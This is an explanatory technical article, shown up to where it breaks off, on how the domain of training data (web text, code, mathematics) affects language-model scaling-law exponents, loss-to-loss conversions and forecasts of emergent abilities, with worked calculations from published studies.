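# How the domain of training data changes language-model scaling laws and forecasts of emergent abilities

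## Scaling laws, exponents and data domains

A scaling law for language models is a formula that relates how well a model predicts text to the model's size, the amount of text it trains on and the computing power used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to dozens or hundreds of small training runs and extend it to larger ones, so a developer can choose the size of an expensive model before paying for it. The best-known laws come from general web text and books, but models also train on code, mathematics, medical text and text that other models wrote. Each of these is a domain, a kind of text with its own source and statistics, and researchers disagree about how far a law from one domain holds in another.

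The disagreement now matters for proposed safety standards as well as training budgets. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should compare their models by prediction error and use that measure to inform shared safety standards. Forecasting from such a measure requires knowing whether a curve for one kind of text predicts abilities that depend on another kind.

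### Loss and its units

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured on text it has not seen before, so a lower loss means better predictions. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, its loss on that token is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 2 bits.

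OpenAI's published figures use log-perplexity, which is another name for the same quantity. They cover 13 base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants, all scored on one fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

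Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which can make comparisons between models misleading. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* with models that have learned nothing and assign equal probability to every token in the vocabulary. The loss of such a model is the logarithm of its vocabulary size, which is 5.5 nats for 256 tokens and 12.2 for 200,000, so the model with the smaller vocabulary looks far better even though both are useless. The problem also occurs in chemistry, where SELFIES and SMILES are two ways of writing a molecule as a string of characters. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) reports that SELFIES gives the lowest loss per token. But SELFIES needs about 155 tokens for a molecule where SMILES needs 47, and its loss per molecule is higher.

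The usual remedy is bits per byte, which measures loss per byte of text instead of per token. The conversion divides the loss per token in nats by ln 2 (about 0.693) and then by the average number of bytes per token (*Byte Language Models*, 2026). *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an average on English text of 4.57 bytes per token for Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer and 6.16 for SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words. Two models with the same loss of 2 nats per token would therefore have different losses in bits per byte: 0.63 with the Llama tokenizer and 0.47, about a quarter lower, with SuperBPE.

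Bits per byte is an improvement, but it isn't neutral either. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that it favors some tokenizers even among their untrained models, with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens scoring best on English web text. They also looked at 85 tokenizers that another researcher had paired with the same network and documents. Across those models, bits per byte on a benchmark's own text explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the link was weaker for the other three benchmarks they tried. Tokenizer differences may also affect OpenAI's curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o.

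A model's losses on different kinds of text can't be compared directly, even with the same tokenizer. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reports that DeepMind's Chinchilla has a loss of 0.337 bits per byte on code from GitHub, 0.667 on web pages and 1.111 on a collection of mathematics problems. The loss on code is low mostly because code is full of keywords, templates and fixed syntax that any decent model can predict, so these figures don't show that Chinchilla is three times as good at programming as at mathematics. The choice of text can also reverse the ranking of two models. Chinchilla has a lower loss than Jurassic-1, a larger model from AI21 Labs, on most of the collections in the paper, but a higher loss on the mathematics problems and on a set of chat logs.

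### The general form of the law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss on web text falls as a power of model size, data and compute, and concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run (Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all), and concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They also proposed the formula that later studies of code and other domains refit:

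L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss of a model with N parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, after training on D tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the level that L approaches but never goes below. In principle it is the randomness of the text itself, since nobody can predict every next word. The term A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^b is the penalty for having finite data. Together they make up the reducible loss, the part that more scale can remove. The coefficients A and B set the initial size of the penalties, and the scaling exponents a and b set how fast the penalties shrink as the model and its data grow.

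Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Roughly seven-eighths of this predicted loss is irreducible, and the exponents affect only the remaining eighth.

The law describes what happens but does not follow from an accepted theory, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls it unclear why loss should follow a power law at all. The constants deserve some caution for the same reason. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fitted the formula above to 117 models of code and got an irreducible loss, E, of about 0.22. A more flexible formula fitted the same runs slightly better and put E at zero, which suggests that its value reflects the choice of formula more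 than a property of code.

Exponents have the same weakness, because a fit can offset a higher floor with a steeper slope. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) give an example from image recognition in which curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fit the data almost equally well. An exponent of 0.24 fit the observed points best, but 0.40 best predicted longer training runs. For language, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reanalyzed the data behind Hoffmann and colleagues' law and found that the formula fits the full set well but predicts held-out runs less accurately as the compute gap between them and the fitted runs grows.

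Training compute C is roughly 6ND operations, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. The compute-optimal choice is the one with the lowest loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses the formula to derive the best number of tokens per parameter, D/N, which grows as C^((a−b)/(a+b)). When the two exponents are equal, this ratio is the same for every budget. The popular rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this case, but it is only approximate. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods gives 20 for a model with a billion parameters and 26.5 for one with a trillion; their fitted formula, with its slightly unequal exponents, gives 27 and 94.

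The best ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on the tokenizer. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models whose tokens averaged from 1 to 12 bytes, and the best ratio stayed nearly constant in bytes per parameter, at about 60 for one of their budgets. That is about 60 tokens per parameter when tokens average 1 byte, and 5 when they average 12.

### Three ways a domain can change the curve

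When a developer fits the law to web text and then to another domain, any of the constants can differ between the two fits, and these constants have very different effects on a forecast.

If two domains differ only in irreducible loss, the gap between their loss curves is the same at every scale. No amount of training removes this gap, so it is of little use for forecasting progress.

A different coefficient makes the reducible part larger or smaller by a fixed factor. If B is twice as large in the new domain and b is 0.28 in both, the model needs about twelve times as much data to bring the data term down to the same level. This multiple is the same at every scale, so a forecaster who has measured it once can correct for it.

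The exponent b affects how much each further increase in data lowers the loss. The table shows how much of the data term B/D^b remains after such increases for two values of b.

| Increase in data | Left with exponent 0.2 | Left with exponent 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 63% | 40% |
| 100 times | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 times | 25% | 6% |

If two domains have data exponents of 0.2 and 0.4 and their data terms start out equal, the term with the smaller exponent is 1.6 times the other after a tenfold increase in data, 2.5 times after a hundredfold increase, and 4 times after a thousandfold increase. Only a difference in exponent makes this ratio grow with scale. The absolute difference eventually shrinks because both terms approach zero. Halving the data term takes 32 times the data with an exponent of 0.2 and less than 6 times with an exponent of 0.4.

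Another advantage of exponents is that they survive a change of units. Kaplan and colleagues expected a new tokenizer to multiply the loss by an overall factor, so they attached no fundamental meaning to the constants that set the height of their curves. Multiplying the formula by a fixed number changes E, A and B but leaves a and b the same. Counting data in bytes instead of tokens changes only B. Exponents can therefore be meaningfully compared between domains even though the constants cannot, to the extent that the conversion factor is the same for small and large models.

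The fitted constants can change surprisingly much, even between fairly similar collections of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refits the law to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, with the two exponents constrained to be equal. Both are 0.353, compared with 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data on the original mixture of web pages, books and news. E also rises, from 1.69 to about 1.87, and B more than triples. Because these constants change too, and only the C4 fit forces the exponents to be equal, the higher data exponent is only weak evidence that models learn faster from C4.

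### Two kinds of experiment

Claims that "code scales differently" can rest on two quite different experiments.

In a same-domain experiment, researchers train and test models on the new domain. Luo and colleagues, for example, trained 117 models on public code from GitHub and tested them on a private codebase of 6.3 million tokens. The comparison curve for ordinary language came from separate models with their own training and test text. This design measures how quickly models learn to predict a domain, but the heights of the two curves can't be compared because the test texts differ in how predictable they are.

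In a fixed-test experiment, researchers change the training mixture (the share of tokens from each domain) but keep the test text the same. Luo and colleagues also ran this kind of experiment, training 117 more models on 70% code and 30% ordinary language and another 117 on the reverse, then scoring all of them on the same private codebase. The heights of these curves are comparable, and a lower curve means that the mixture prepares models better for that particular text. OpenAI's curve also uses a fixed test sample, but without controls on training, so anything about the training may change from one model to the next.

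A result from one design does not settle a question about the other. Loss on code could fall steeply with scale when models train on code, even if that training does little to help them predict medical text. Kaplan and colleagues' early evidence on domains fits neither design, because they varied only the test text. They trained their models on a single web collection and found that loss on books and Wikipedia fell with nearly the same exponent as loss on the web text. This is good evidence about how learning from web pages transfers, but they did not train any of those models on a different domain.

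The word "exponent" can also refer to how the best model size grows with compute, which does not determine how fast loss falls. Hoffmann and colleagues ran same-domain experiments on C4 and GitHub code and found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on code. They took this as a sign that their results do not depend on the dataset, as long as training does not repeat it. But these powers describe how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Under the formula, they equal b/(a+b), which depends only on the ratio of the two scaling exponents. If both exponents were 0.2 in one domain and 0.4 in another, the power would be 0.50 in both, but loss would fall much faster in the second.

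### Emergent abilities

Loss is an average over many tokens, but the main concern is particular abilities, especially safety-relevant ones such as finding flaws in software, supplying knowledge useful for biological weapons or automating AI research. An ability is emergent if smaller models score near chance on it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps are real and how many result from how tests are scored.

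Forecasters of dangerous capabilities care about exponents because loss falls smoothly even while a test score is still at chance, so the loss curve may be their only early signal. If an ability appears once the data term in the loss has fallen to 40% of its present value, reaching it takes about ten times as much data with an exponent of 0.4 and about a hundred times as much with an exponent of 0.2.

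## The view that one loss curve predicts the others

A forecaster with a loss curve for web text can still forecast abilities that depend on code, even if the loss curves for web text and code have different exponents, as long as they can convert one curve into the other. Some researchers think this conversion is fairly simple and that a model's abilities follow from its loss. If both claims hold, a developer could learn most of what matters from a single curve. Pachocki's proposal to compare developers by log-perplexity depends on something close to this.

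The best evidence for each claim comes from a 2024 paper whose models are small by current standards. Later work has tested parts of both claims.

### Deriving the conversion

Suppose a developer trains one series of models on web text and another on code, with the same compute budgets C for both. If reducible loss is a power of compute in each series, then

L_web − E_web = F · C^(−p)

L_code − E_code = G · C^(−q)

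Here E_web and E_code are the irreducible losses, F and G set the heights of the two curves, and p and q are their exponents. The first equation can be solved for compute, which gives C = ((L_web − E_web)/F)^(−1/p). Substituting this into the second equation removes compute altogether:

L_code − E_code = K · (L_web − E_web)^k, where k = q/p and K = G/F^k

Researchers call this loss-to-loss law a shifted power law because the power applies to each loss only after its irreducible part is subtracted.

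This law holds even when the exponents p and q differ, but a forecaster needs to know k. If p and q are equal, k is 1 and the relation is a straight line. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.4, k is 2, so halving the reducible loss on web text cuts the reducible loss on code to a quarter.

The derivation assumes that both curves are power laws over the range being compared. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the power law as only the middle part of a longer curve, which starts on a plateau where the model does no better than a best guess and ends at the irreducible loss. A conversion fitted where both curves follow power laws may fail where one is still on its plateau.

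### Six datasets, from web pages to code

In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested the law on six very different datasets. StarCoder is entirely code, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are web pages with little or no code, ProofPile 2 is mostly mathematical and scientific text, and SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus combine several sources. The team trained 88 models on each dataset, 528 in all, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and the same tokenizer. To check the predictions, they held out six larger models, one per dataset, each with 3.3 billion parameters and trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit.

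Their train-to-train relation, derived above, compares the losses of two models that have the same size and number of training tokens but different training data, each measured on the kind of text it was trained on. The table shows the fitted constants for predicting loss on the other five datasets from loss on FineWeb-Edu, which has an irreducible loss of 1.97.

| Predicted dataset | Exponent k | Multiplier K | Irreducible loss |
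|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.17 |
| SlimPajama | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.97 |
| SmolLM Corpus | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.53 |
| ProofPile 2 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 1.32 |
| StarCoder | 1.10 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

These datasets differ mostly in the multiplier K and the irreducible loss. Over all pairs of datasets, K ranged from 0.55 to 1.72, while the exponent k ranged only from 0.88 to 1.13, with both extremes between StarCoder and SlimPajama. Even so, Brandfonbrener and colleagues report that straight-line fits, which fix k at 1, would predict the larger models' losses substantially worse.

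The constants can be used to predict loss on code. For a model with 3.3 billion parameters and about 50 billion training tokens, the law fitted to FineWeb-Edu gives a loss of 2.22, of which 0.25 is reducible. The predicted reducible loss on StarCoder is then 0.63 × 0.25^1.10, or 0.14. Adding the irreducible loss of 0.85 gives 0.99, which matches the law fitted directly to the StarCoder runs. If a larger model reduced the FineWeb-Edu loss to 2.10, the formula would predict a loss of 0.92 for its counterpart on StarCoder.

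Some of this agreement arises because both fits use the same small StarCoder runs. The six larger models are a better test, and their results were close to the curves.

### One model on two kinds of text

The prediction above is about a model trained on code. A developer may instead want to know how well a model trained on web pages will predict code. The train-to-test relation describes this by comparing two losses of the same model, one on the kind of text it was trained on and one on another kind. The formula is the same, except that the irreducible loss on the other kind of text is the loss that would remain after unlimited training on the original data.

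Kaplan and colleagues had seen this pattern for books and Wikipedia and took it to be a straight line. With more varied data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that some of the lines bend. When models train on FineWeb, for example, each drop in loss on web text brings a smaller drop in loss on the code in StarCoder, and the code loss levels off well above what training on code can reach. The web curve can still be used to predict these models' code loss, but the forecast is that they will stay fairly bad at code.

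On multiple-choice tests, the curves often bend the other way. The team measured the loss on the correct answer. For ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, they fitted k = 0.36 and K = 4.68 with FineWeb-Edu as the training data. Under this fit, lowering the FineWeb-Edu loss from 2.97 to 2.47 lowers the ARC-Easy loss by about 1.0, and a further drop of half that size, to 2.22, lowers it by another 0.8. The ARC-Easy loss falls faster relative to the training loss as training progresses, but the change is smooth, so extrapolation can predict it.

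Their third relation, test-to-test, compares models trained on different datasets by their losses on the same test. It is useful for choosing training data but noisier than the first two, because both losses come from small tests. The fits were cleanest on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description.

Predicting accuracy was harder than predicting loss. The power law can't represent the range where weak models score at chance, and the team's attempts to add this range helped on some tests but introduced errors on others. Accuracy followed roughly the same trend for models from all six datasets when plotted against loss on the correct answers, but each dataset had its own trend when plotted against training loss. Loss on the test's correct answers is therefore more useful than training loss for predicting a score after a change of data.

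### A theory in which the exponents are equal

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect simple conversions. They argue that the exponents come from general features of current language models and that the training data mainly changes the coefficients.

The argument has three parts. First, as a model learns to make confident predictions, its gradients (the signals that update its parameters) shrink in a way that makes the loss from incomplete training fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. Second, a model has to represent more features than it has internal dimensions, and the resulting interference falls in inverse proportion to its width. Third, the layers partly average out each other's errors, so another part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to depth.

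The number of parameters grows roughly as width squared times depth. With the best balance of width and depth, loss from limited model size falls as the one-third power of parameters. Training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens when data is not repeated, so loss from limited data also falls as the one-third power of tokens. Splitting compute optimally between parameters and data gives an exponent of one-sixth for compute. If this were true of every domain, p and q would both be one-sixth, k would be 1, and every conversion would be a straight line.

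The evidence for such a strong claim is incomplete. Liu and Gore fitted three families of models, and when they let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. But the Pythia models all trained on the same collection of text, and Liu and Gore leave controlled changes of training data to future work. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to six different datasets and got data exponents of 0.42 to 0.45, which are close to one another but well above one-third. Their results suggest that exponents are similar across these datasets, but give less support to a universal value.

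### Where the conversion can fail

The conversion needs some runs on the new data, because K, k and the irreducible loss on code can't be worked out from the web curve. To test how many runs are enough, Brandfonbrener and colleagues took a law fitted to all 88 models on one dataset, translated it to a second dataset using only eight runs, and checked it against all 88 runs on the second. The translated laws explained about 99% of the variation in loss, almost as much as laws fitted to all 88 runs. Laws fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45% and 97.5%, depending on the dataset.

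The benefit was smaller for predicting the test losses of the 3.3-billion-parameter models. On HellaSwag, the test-to-test relation had an average error of 1.2%, compared with 1.7% for extrapolating the new dataset's own runs by compute. On ARC-Easy, the best method was off by about 10%. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, plain extrapolation was slightly better than either conversion.

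Eight runs may also be too few if the training settings are poor. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and found no usable scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale; they needed 256 for an accurate one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one recipe throughout, which worked well on their six datasets, but they warn that the results may not hold under other settings.

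A more basic problem is that nobody can observe irreducible loss directly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same FineWeb-Edu runs and estimated it at 1.97 with one and 2.00 with the other. For a small model with a loss of 3, that difference changes the reducible loss by only 3%. For a model with a loss of 2.10, the reducible loss is either 0.13 or 0.10, and the first is 30% larger. In their fit, reducible loss falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.22, so a 30% difference in reducible loss corresponds to more than a threefold difference in compute.

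The problem gets worse as models improve, when accurate forecasts matter most. Below a loss of 1.97, the conversion from FineWeb-Edu gives no prediction because the reducible loss would be negative. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested their fits with a twentyfold extrapolation, and they expect that if the fits fail beyond that range, the likely cause will be errors in estimating irreducible loss. Their extrapolation reached 10^21 operations, but Chinchilla had already used nearly 600 times as many in 2022.

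The choice of formula causes another difficulty. Hoffmann and colleagues' law adds a term for model size to a term for data, and raising such a sum to a power k other than 1 doesn't give another sum of the same kind. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore used a modified law:

L(N, D) = E + ((A/N)^(a/b) + B/D)^b

The conversion multiplies both exponents, a and b, by k, so their ratio stays the same. This implies that the best model size for a given compute budget is the same for all data that the conversion covers. The paper's fits are consistent with this, since the best size grows as compute to the power 0.50 to 0.52 on all six datasets. But the original formula, fitted to the same runs, gives a power of 0.50 for FineWeb-Edu and 0.45 for StarCoder. The apparent agreement across domains therefore depends partly on a formula chosen to make the conversion work.

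### Equal loss and equal scores

Even a perfect conversion between losses would be of little use for safety if loss were unrelated to what models can do. The main evidence that they are related comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and tested a saved copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

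All the models took the same 12 tests, half in English and half in Chinese, which covered factual questions, reading, common sense, exams and school mathematics. When the team plotted scores against training loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. At a loss of about 2.0, for example, their scores on the factual test TriviaQA were indistinguishable. Plotting scores against compute gave a separate curve for each size on most tests. Loss therefore predicted scores better than compute did, and it made little difference whether a model had reached a given loss through more parameters or more data.

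On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese. The threshold was about the same for all four, which is surprising because exams and word problems require different skills and answer formats. Du and colleagues suggest that these four tests are harder than the other eight.

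Other researchers had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Du and colleagues checked this on MMLU and C-Eval with two smoother measures: the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities given to all the options. The threshold remained with both measures. Before the loss fell to 2.2, the Brier score improved only to 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%.

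They then redefined emergence in terms of loss: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Combined with a scaling law, a threshold gives a forecast. If the amount of data is fixed and loss follows E + (N₀/N)^a, where N₀ is a fitted constant, the model crosses a threshold T once

N ≥ N₀ · (T − E)^(−1/a)

Uncertainty about irreducible loss also makes forecasts of abilities uncertain. Suppose the loss threshold for an ability is 2.2, the exponent in the formula is 0.34, and the forecast assumes that loss approaches 1.8 as the model grows. If the limit is actually 1.9, the model has to be 2.3 times as large as forecast to reach the threshold.

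More than 30 models support the claim that equal loss goes with equal scores, but the threshold claim has less support because only the three largest runs crossed the threshold. The 28 smaller models stayed near chance on all four harder tests. Du and colleagues also found that within each of two public model families, LLaMA and Pythia, models of different sizes mostly followed the same curve. They could not confirm the thresholds in either family, because even the largest Pythia model performs at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and the LLaMA developers had not released the intermediate checkpoints needed for the test.

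### A fixed mixture

Du and colleagues used the same training corpus, tokenizer and architecture for all the models they trained. The corpus had four English tokens for every Chinese one, and code made up 10% of the English part. Their result therefore applies to models trained on the same data mixture, and they say that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable.

Changing the mixture can shift the average loss even if the model is no better at anything. Suppose a model's loss on code is half its loss on other text. If code goes from 10% to 40% of the mixture, the average loss falls by about 16% even if the model doesn't improve on either kind of text. A loss threshold of 2.2 would then mark a different level of ability on the new mixture than on the old one. Du and colleagues suggest scoring all models on one public sample, with a correction for vocabulary size. This would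 remove the shift in the average, but their experiments can't establish whether the thresholds would stay the same.

### Tests since 2024

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) tested loss-to-loss laws on more than 6,000 saved models, including some that use Mamba, an architecture quite different from the transformers behind most language models. Shifted power laws fitted well across architectures, tokenizers and training settings, except for some models at high loss early in training. However, changing the training data moved models onto a different curve. Mamba never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, so its accuracy was uninformative, but its loss on the correct answers still followed the predicted curve.

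*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested loss thresholds on a smaller scale, using small transformers of four sizes trained to predict number sequences that stop and later resume after a label. The larger models needed fewer training examples to learn to use the label to resume the right sequence, but the ability appeared at about the same loss for every size, a mean squared error of around 0.065, though in one version of the test the smallest model gained it at a somewhat higher loss. The result supports a loss threshold in an artificial task, but all four models learned from the same kind of data, which is also a limit of Du and colleagues' work.

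Some evidence also suggests that models acquire abilities in a similar order, though how similar the order looks depends a good deal on when a task counts as learned. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which tasks emerged for 36 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.86 when a task counted as learned once its score passed a fixed threshold of 0.5, but 0.53 when the threshold was half of each model's own best score.

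Loss matches ability less closely after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. Du and colleagues tested their models by prompting alone, whereas *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) measured reasoning scores after fine-tuning. Models with lower loss before fine-tuning usually scored better afterwards, but some models with similar losses scored differently, and sometimes the model with the lower loss did worse.

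Lourie and colleagues call the match between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence", and rely on it to compare model designs using small training runs. They assume it only for models with the same pretraining data, and expect research on changing the data to need different techniques.

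## The view that each domain scales at its own rate

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' conversions work well partly because the exponents on their six datasets were close. Other researchers have measured larger differences, mainly on code, and argue that a developer should fit a separate law for each domain. Domains could differ in how fast loss falls with compute or in how a developer should split compute between a larger model and more data, and the evidence on code is strongest for a difference in the split.

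### Why exponents might depend on the text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect exponents to differ between domains. Words further back in a text help predict the next one, but only weakly. The correlation between two tokens n positions apart falls roughly as n^(−β). A sample of D tokens contains random noise, which hides any correlation weaker than about D^(−1/2). A model trained on D tokens can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). If the loss remaining after using n tokens of context falls as n^(−γ), the data exponent is γ/(2β).

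Researchers can measure β and γ from the text without training a model. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is about 0.27 and β is 0.94. These values give a data exponent of about 0.14, which matches the loss curve of models trained on WikiText. If correlations in another collection faded half as fast with distance, halving β, and γ stayed the same, the exponent would be about 0.29.

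The view that each domain scales at its own rate conflicts with Liu and Gore's theory, in which the data changes only the coefficients. But the evidence for this view so far comes from two collections of ordinary language. The theory behind it makes it plausible that code has its own exponent, but doesn't establish how large the difference is.

### A law for code

The best direct evidence comes from Luo and colleagues' 117 models of pure code. They trained nine model sizes on thirteen amounts of data each, from 2 to 128 billion tokens. The smallest model has 0.2 billion parameters and the largest in their list of configurations has 3.2 billion, although their summary gives 3.8 billion. The training collection came with duplicates already removed, and the team cut its HTML by 95% and its Java by half so that these languages would not dominate. Fitting Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the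 results gave

L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

A comparison with web text needs an equally careful law for web text, and Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants are a poor choice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original runs from a published chart by reading each model's loss from the color of its dot. They found that the published formula fit these runs badly. The fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, which one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed, and rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse still. Their corrected law is

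L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table compares the two laws.

| | Code | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter exponent a | 0.485 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent b | 0.298 | 0.366 |
| Increase in parameters that halves the parameter term | 4.2 times | 7.3 times |
| Increase in data that halves the data term | 10 times | 6.7 times |

Code models gain more from extra parameters and less from extra data. This surprised Luo and colleagues, who had expected larger models to stop helping sooner on code than on ordinary language.

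The second half of this finding depends on the correction. Hoffmann and colleagues' original data exponent was 0.285, slightly below the exponent for code, so comparing code with their published law would suggest that models learn a little faster from code than from web text. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of each of their exponents at about 0.02, so the gap of 0.07 in the data exponents is fairly large by comparison. But an error in the original fitting procedure hid that gap for two years.

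### Dividing a compute budget

These exponents have a practical consequence for how large a code model should be. Suppose a developer has a fixed compute budget C = 6ND. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

At this point, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as adding 1% more data, so shifting compute from one to the other gains nothing. Solving for the number of tokens per parameter gives

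D/N = (bB/(aA))^(2/(a+b)) · (C/6)^((a−b)/(a+b))

The exponent on C is (0.4853 − 0.2983)/(0.4853 + 0.2983), or 0.24, for code and −0.03 for web text. Luo and colleagues used a budget of 5.36 × 10^21 operations for their largest test. At that budget, the first factor for code is about 0.002 and the second is about 100,000, which gives 199 tokens per parameter. The same calculation gives 21 for web text.

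| Compute budget (operations) | Best tokens per parameter, code | Best tokens per parameter, web text |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 77 | 23 |
| 5.36 × 10^21 | 199 | 21 |
| 10^24 | about 690 | 18 |
| 10^26 | about 2,100 | 16 |

With 5.36 × 10^21 operations, the developer should train a code model with 2.1 billion parameters on about 420 billion tokens, or a web-text model with 6.6 billion parameters on about 136 billion tokens. The last two rows are far outside the range of the code experiments and mainly show how quickly the two laws diverge.

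The near-constant ratio for web text is better supported. The slight downward trend is within Besiroglu and colleagues' margin of error, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also found that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice still holds when details of their analysis change. The rising ratio for code is less certain, partly because Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on GitHub code suggested the opposite trend.

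### Testing the ratio

Luo and colleagues tested their prediction with three more models, all trained with roughly the same compute. One used 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for web text, and the others used 150 and 424. They chose 150 because a more flexible formula, the Farseer law, predicted the lowest loss at that ratio.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Measured loss | Predicted, Hoffmann formula | Predicted, Farseer |
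|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 |

The model trained on 150 tokens per parameter had the lowest loss, even though it was about a third the size of the model trained on 20. Its loss was only 1.2% lower, but if the irreducible loss is 0.22, its reducible loss was about 8% lower. This is good evidence that following the rule for web text wastes compute on code, because all three models were trained on the same kind of data and evaluated on the same test.

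The test is weaker evidence of where the best ratio lies. The fitted law puts it at 199 tokens per parameter, but its predicted losses at 150 and 199 differ by less than 0.0001, far too little for single training runs to distinguish. Both formulas also wrongly predicted that, of the other two models, the one trained at 424 tokens per parameter would beat the one trained at 20. A parabola through the three measured losses, with the ratio on a logarithmic scale, has its minimum at about 80. Three points can't locate a minimum precisely, but they suggest that the fitted laws overestimate how much data code needs. Even 80 would be about four times the best ratio for web text.

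The Hoffmann formula's predicted losses are off by 1.7% to 3.5%. Most of the loss is irreducible under that formula, so the errors are much larger relative to the reducible part, which the formula overestimates by about a quarter at 150 tokens per parameter. That is a substantial error for an extrapolation to only about twice the compute of the largest model in the fit.

The Farseer law predicted the losses more accurately, with errors of about 1% or less, but its data exponent depends on model size, which complicates the idea of a single exponent for code. With Luo and colleagues' constants, the exponent falls from about 0.35 for a model with 0.2 billion parameters to about 0.20 for one with 3 billion. A study that used mostly small models could therefore report a higher data exponent for code than one that used mostly large models.

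### Nearly equal progress with compute

A forecaster usually wants to know how fast loss will fall as compute grows, and on this question the two laws agree surprisingly well. If the developer always chooses the best ratio, model size grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and data as C^(a/(a+b)). Both parts of the reducible loss then fall as

C^(−ab/(a+b))

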